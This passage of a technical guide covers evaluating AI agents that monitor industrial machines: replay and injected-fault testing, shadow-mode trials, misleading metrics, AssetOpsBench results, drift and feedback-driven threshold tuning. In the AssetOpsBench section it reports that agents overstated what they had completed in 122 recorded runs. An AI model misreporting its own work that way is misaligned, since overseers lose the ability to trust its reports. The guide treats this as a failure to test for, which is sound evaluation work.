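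When the agent is tested by replaying past data, software has to hide records written after the moment being replayed. Otherwise the agent can seem to detect a worn bearing by reading the work order for its replacement.

Engineers can estimate the agent's recall and detection delay by testing it on recordings of past faults, but they can't estimate its precision this way, because faults are far more common in the recordings than in normal operation. Löwenmark and colleagues built a prototype whose alarms were meaningful 75% of the time in a test on annotated data, but they warn against comparing this figure directly with those for existing systems, which analysts also judge on healthy and unannotated data. Engineers should also test the agent on some faults that they did not use to design it. Wu's fixed rules caught all six of the past errors that had inspired them, but none of four new ones.

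Testers can inject a fault by using software to add the knocks of a bearing's damaged outer ring to a healthy recording and make them gradually stronger. Technicians can also loosen a sensor or unplug its cable. A full simulator allows more variety, but simulated data is generally not a sufficient replacement for real data, according to *NoBOOM*, a collection that includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), a benchmark on a pilot-scale distillation plant, explains that simulators miss the noise and irregular faults of real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found that detection rates for simulated attacks did not carry over from a simulator to real plant data.

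Wu also disabled each rule in turn and confirmed that the error it guarded against then went uncaught. A plant could similarly remove the bearing-frequency signal and replay the pump fault. If the agent still reports a worn outer ring, it is using another source, perhaps an old work order.

In shadow mode, the crew doesn't see the agent's verdicts. Someone outside the crew has to read them and step in if a machine might injure someone, even though this affects the trial. The trial log should record each intervention, because nobody will learn what would have happened without it.

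Wu's observer raised a systematic false alarm on its first production run because it misclassified a repeated star-rating field as filler text. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the observer issued no verdicts during the next 26 days in shadow mode. Before switching it to live operation, Wu discovered that the program never loaded the setting that controlled the switch. A plant should therefore check that a test alert reaches a technician's phone before assuming that the agent is live.

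Releasing the agent to one crew is the first chance to measure how people respond to it. The existing alarms and manual rounds should continue, so that a fault the agent misses does no more harm than it would have before. A crew that volunteered may be more patient than the next one, so the plant should add crews one at a time.

### Measures to report together

Each measure in the table can look good while the agent gets worse.

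| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per worker per shift | False alerts divided by the number of worker-shifts | An agent that never alerts scores zero |
| Precision | Correct alerts divided by alerts with a known outcome | It rises if the agent reports only obvious faults |
| Recall | Faults reported in time divided by all known faults | It rises if the agent alerts about everything |
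| Detection delay | Time from the start of a fault to the first correct alert | It leaves out missed faults |
| Share of alerts acted on | Alerts that led to an inspection or other action, divided by all alerts | It rises if supervisors demand an inspection every time |
| Time to respond | Time from a correct alert to the first action | It leaves out alerts that nobody answered |
| Faults found first by people | Faults that workers found before the agent reported them | It falls if workers stop looking |

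A test's results also depend on whether it counts events or individual readings. *VitalAgent* (2026), a study of an agent that monitors heart rhythm through wearable sensors, counts missed episodes of irregular rhythm and reports unmatched alerts per hour. For a plant, the equivalents are missed faults and false alerts per shift. Scoring every reading separately can reward detectors for catching as many abnormal readings as possible, and Kampourakis and colleagues warn that detectors tuned this way can split one event into many alerts.

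Suppose a plant has 20 faults a month and two technicians who each work 30 shifts. After complaints about false alerts, an engineer raises the agent's threshold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 18 | 9 |
| False alerts | 42 | 6 |
| False alerts per worker per shift | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Precision | 30% | 60% |
| Share of alerts acted on | 60% | 90% |
| Average time to respond | 4 hours | 1 hour |
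| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| Faults left for people to find | 2 | 11 |

The change improves four of the six measures listed under the raw counts, and the technicians are probably happier. But if they respond to correct and false alerts equally often, they now act on about eight of the 20 faults, down from about 11. A monthly report that left out recall and faults found by people would make the change look like a success.

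### What AssetOpsBench tests

The best-known benchmark for industrial maintenance agents, *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tests how well agents answer requests, not how well they monitor equipment in the background. It has 141 scenarios, which IBM researchers developed with reliability engineers over 18 months. The data come from four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre and include 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders. In one scenario, the agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use for a given week, and should respond that the data don't allow a forecast because the chiller was off.

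GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% of the tasks when a supervising model chose each step as it went along and 38% when that model had to write a full plan first. Letting specialist agents ask the supervisor for clarification raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%. The 881 recorded runs included 160 cases of poor recovery from errors and 122 in which the agent overstated what it had completed. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but these types of failure are still worth testing for.

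Results also varied widely by equipment. On additional scenarios, agents did almost perfectly on 42 tasks from a system in production but completed only 26.7% of 15 tasks about compressor faults on a metro train. Buyers should therefore ask for results on the types of machine in their own plant.

A public competition used the same benchmark. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered but only 11 received a full ranking. All used the same older model, Llama 3 70B, and improved either its planning instructions or the software that carried out the plan. The winner scored 57.0. The maximum was about 90 instead of 100 because an error in the scoring formula almost eliminated a component that should have counted for 10%.

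Each team's software faced 11 public scenarios and 11 hidden ones about other types of equipment. For the 13 teams in the execution track, public and hidden scores had a correlation of −0.13. With so few teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45, so public scores may still be useful. But one team fell from 73% on the public scenarios to 45% on the hidden ones, while two others rose from 45% to 64%. The hardest scenarios in both sets concerned work orders. The most common failure labels were a missing final answer (3,588 instances) and poor error handling (2,827). Inaction occurred 1,089 times.

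The benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios, of which 120 concern monitoring rules and anomaly detection. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) adds power transformers and a tool that writes new scenarios automatically. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) stored the plant's data as a graph of linked records and had GPT-4 write database queries. This raised its score on 139 of the original scenarios from 65% to 82–83%. They reached 99% without a language model, using code hand-written for the benchmark's types of question. That code produced 53 of the 139 answers without using the plant's data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company behind the graph database, but they disclose how much the 99% depends on code written for this test.

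A good score on such questions is weak evidence that an agent will interrupt people at the right time. An agent could answer every maintenance question correctly and still wake a technician needlessly every night. Someone who asks about a chiller has already decided that it deserves attention, whereas a background agent has to decide that itself. In the example plant, it should alert someone on only about one in 48,000 checks.

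Engineers can test how the agent interrupts people by feeding it long stretches of mostly healthy data without asking it anything, then scoring when it alerts, whom it contacts and when it stays silent. They can still use the benchmark to check whether the agent finds the right work order once it has a reason to look.

### Twelve days without a verdict

After its shadow period, Wu's observer ran live for 12 recorded days and raised no verdicts. With no alerts to count, its precision was 0/0, which Wu had committed in advance to reporting as undefined so that nobody could present the lack of alerts as 100% precision. By early October 2026, another 56 days had passed without a verdict.

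The silence does put an upper limit on the estimated rate of false alarms. If they come at random at a steady rate, the 12 days without one put that rate at no more than one every four days, with 95% confidence. After 68 days without one, the limit falls to about one every 23 days. But an observer that had stopped working would also raise no alarms. Wu therefore counts any relevant failure that a person finds first as a miss by the observer. Nobody found such a failure in the 12 days, so the trial did not measure recall either.

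Wu also logged the observer's own failures, recording ten by the end of the study. In one, the observer wrongly flagged a complete report as cut off because it had read only the first 2,000 characters. In another, its test software added fake failures to the live history for about two months. The observer's normal operation alone revealed none of the ten, which is a good reason to have a person review the monitoring software as well as its alerts.

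Plants have more faults to learn from, but measuring an agent's recall still takes months. With a new fault every two days, the example plant would see about 15 in a month. If the agent detected 14 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from 68% to almost 100%. The plant would need about 73 faults, or five months of data, to estimate a recall of about 95% to within five percentage points.

Waiting for rare, serious faults to occur would take too long to be a practical way to test the agent. To establish a recall above 95%, the agent would have to detect 59 such faults without a miss, which would take 118 years if the plant loses its cooling once every two years. Evidence about these faults has to come from injected faults and from other plants with similar equipment, and the plant should keep its conventional alarm for them regardless.

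### When sensors, conditions and models change

A successful trial shows how one agent performed in one set of conditions. CISA and ASD's ACSC list process model drift over time as one of the risks that plant owners have to manage.

Sensor drift can make an agent look better while it detects fewer faults. In the earlier pump example, the alert limit for vibration is 3.5 mm/s. If the sensor starts to read 0.5 mm/s too high, the share of healthy readings above the limit rises from 0.13% to 2.3%, and technicians will soon complain. If it reads 0.5 mm/s too low, false alerts almost disappear, but the share of faulty readings above the limit falls from 31% to 16%. Nobody complains about that, so technicians should regularly check the sensors against a hand-held instrument, including sensors on machines that never cause an alert.

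Changes in operating conditions can also make a detector less accurate. EDF, the French electricity company, uses a detector called TAMIS to find odd patterns in its daily production forecasts. Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026) report in *From Benchmarks to Production* that most of TAMIS's false positives come from conditions unlike those in its training data. When they applied a trained version to thermal power-station data it had not seen, its score on a measure combining precision and recall fell by about 34%. The score of one of its component detectors, used alone, fell by 53%. A plant that changes its raw material, operating speed or a major machine should repeat the healthy replay with new recordings before trusting the old false-alert rate.

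Replacing the language model can change the agent even more. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in monitors that predict when a robot arm will fail at a task. They replayed 434 recorded runs of real robots, switching the task and the version of the robot's control model with no signal to the monitor. Before the switch, a monitor with fixed settings gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one 62% of the time. After the switch, it did so 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

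Before the switch, a monitor that learned from the outcome of each run was less accurate than the fixed one, at 56%. After the switch it reached 66%, though it was no better than the fixed one for the first ten runs. Continual learning therefore helps after a change but can reduce accuracy when nothing has changed.

A plant should have its supplier keep the model version fixed and give notice of upgrades. The plant can then repeat the replays and injected-fault tests on the new version, and run it in shadow mode beside the old one. Health checks need updating too. Wu found a weekly check that had passed for three months while testing a backup model instead of the main one.

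### Learning from feedback

Feedback can also make the agent less sensitive by mistake. In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting the robot monitor's alarm threshold *τ*. After a run, the software applies

*τ* ← *τ* + *η*(*a* − *α*),

where *a* is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, *α* is the target alarm rate and *η* sets the size of the step. With *α* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet run lowers it by 0.005. The threshold settles where one run in ten causes an alarm.

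| Runs used to adjust the threshold | False alarms on successful runs | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.5% | 29% |
| Successful runs only | 8% | 94% |

When the software used every run to set the alarm threshold, correct alarms raised the threshold as well as false ones. About a third of the runs appear to have failed, so a monitor that raises an alarm on only 10% of all runs can flag at most about 30% of the failures. Using only successful runs applies the 10% target to false alarms alone. Even with this method, false alarms rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

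In the example plant, faults are such a small share of checks that including them would hardly change the threshold. The danger is greater if the agent adjusts itself to meet a target number of alerts, because it would then become less sensitive in a month with many real faults, when the plant most needs it. Only alerts on machines that someone has confirmed to be healthy should count as false.

Technicians also dismiss alerts when they are busy or distrust the agent, so a dismissal does not confirm that an alert was false. Suppose technicians inspect 40 of 100 alerts, find 20 real faults and dismiss the other 60 without looking. Counting every dismissal as a false alert gives a precision of 20%. If an engineer then inspects a random 20 of the dismissed alerts and finds four real faults, the 60 probably contain about 12, which raises the estimated precision to about 32%. An agent trained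 on the dismissals would learn to treat those faults as normal.

The feedback form therefore needs at least four options: fault confirmed, inspected and healthy, not inspected, and inconclusive. Wu's rules exclude inconclusive cases from the precision calculation. A plant should still report how many there are, because leaving out many difficult cases could make the agent look better than it is.

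Repairs can also hide whether an alert was correct. Jadhav and colleagues note that stopping a robot's run hides how it would have ended. Similarly, if a bearing is replaced after an alert, no one can see whether it would have failed, so a technician should examine the old bearing before throwing it away.

At EDF, experts accept or reject the alerts in a daily report, and engineers can use these decisions to retrain the detector. The report contains only the highest-ranked cases, so a plant that copies this method should add some randomly chosen low-ranked ones. The plant should also test each retrained version on data from past faults before using it, and keep the old version in case recall has fallen.

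### A decision after one month in shadow mode

Suppose the example plant runs its agent in shadow mode for 30 days. If released, the agent would send its alerts to two day-shift technicians, so the trial covers 60 worker-shifts. A reliability engineer takes a hand-held reading after each alert, but tells the technicians only about faults that could injure someone, stop the process or break a machine before the next weekly round. The technicians continue their rounds as usual. The numbers are invented.

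The agent produces 40 alerts, of which 13 are correct, 23 are false and four are inconclusive. Of the 15 faults discovered during the month, the agent reports 12 in time, reports one after a technician has found it, and misses two. The plant set its limits before the trial.

| Measure | Limit for release to one crew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per worker per shift | At most 0.5 | 23/60 = 0.38 |
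| Precision | At least 25% | 13/36 = 36% |
| Recall | At least 70% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Median detection delay | At most 7 days | 4 days |
| Faults found first by people | At most 4 | 3 |
| Missed faults that could stop the process | 0 | 0 |
| Share acted on and time to respond | No limit yet | Not measurable in shadow mode |

Even if all four inconclusive alerts were false, the agent would still pass, with 0.45 false alerts per worker per shift and 33% precision. The engineer stepped in twice, for bearings that seemed unlikely to last until the next round. If even one of them would have failed, the warning saved $10,000, while 40 inspections at $100 each cost $4,000. The plant will go ahead with one crew. It will stop the release if false alerts exceed 0.5 per worker per shift over any two weeks, or if the technicians inspect fewer than half of the correct alerts within two days.

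The plant manager also asks whether the agent can replace the weekly rounds. It can't, because the rounds found the three faults that the agent missed or reported late. The agent reported 12 of 15 faults in time, so its true recall could be anywhere from 52% to 96%, and the count leaves out any fault that both the agent and the technicians missed.

Suppose the plant will end its rounds only once it is 95% confident that the agent's recall is above 90%. The agent would then have to report each of the next 29 faults in time, which would take about two months. Even an agent with a true recall of 95% would manage that less than a quarter of the time, so the plant should expect to keep its rounds for much longer than the trial.
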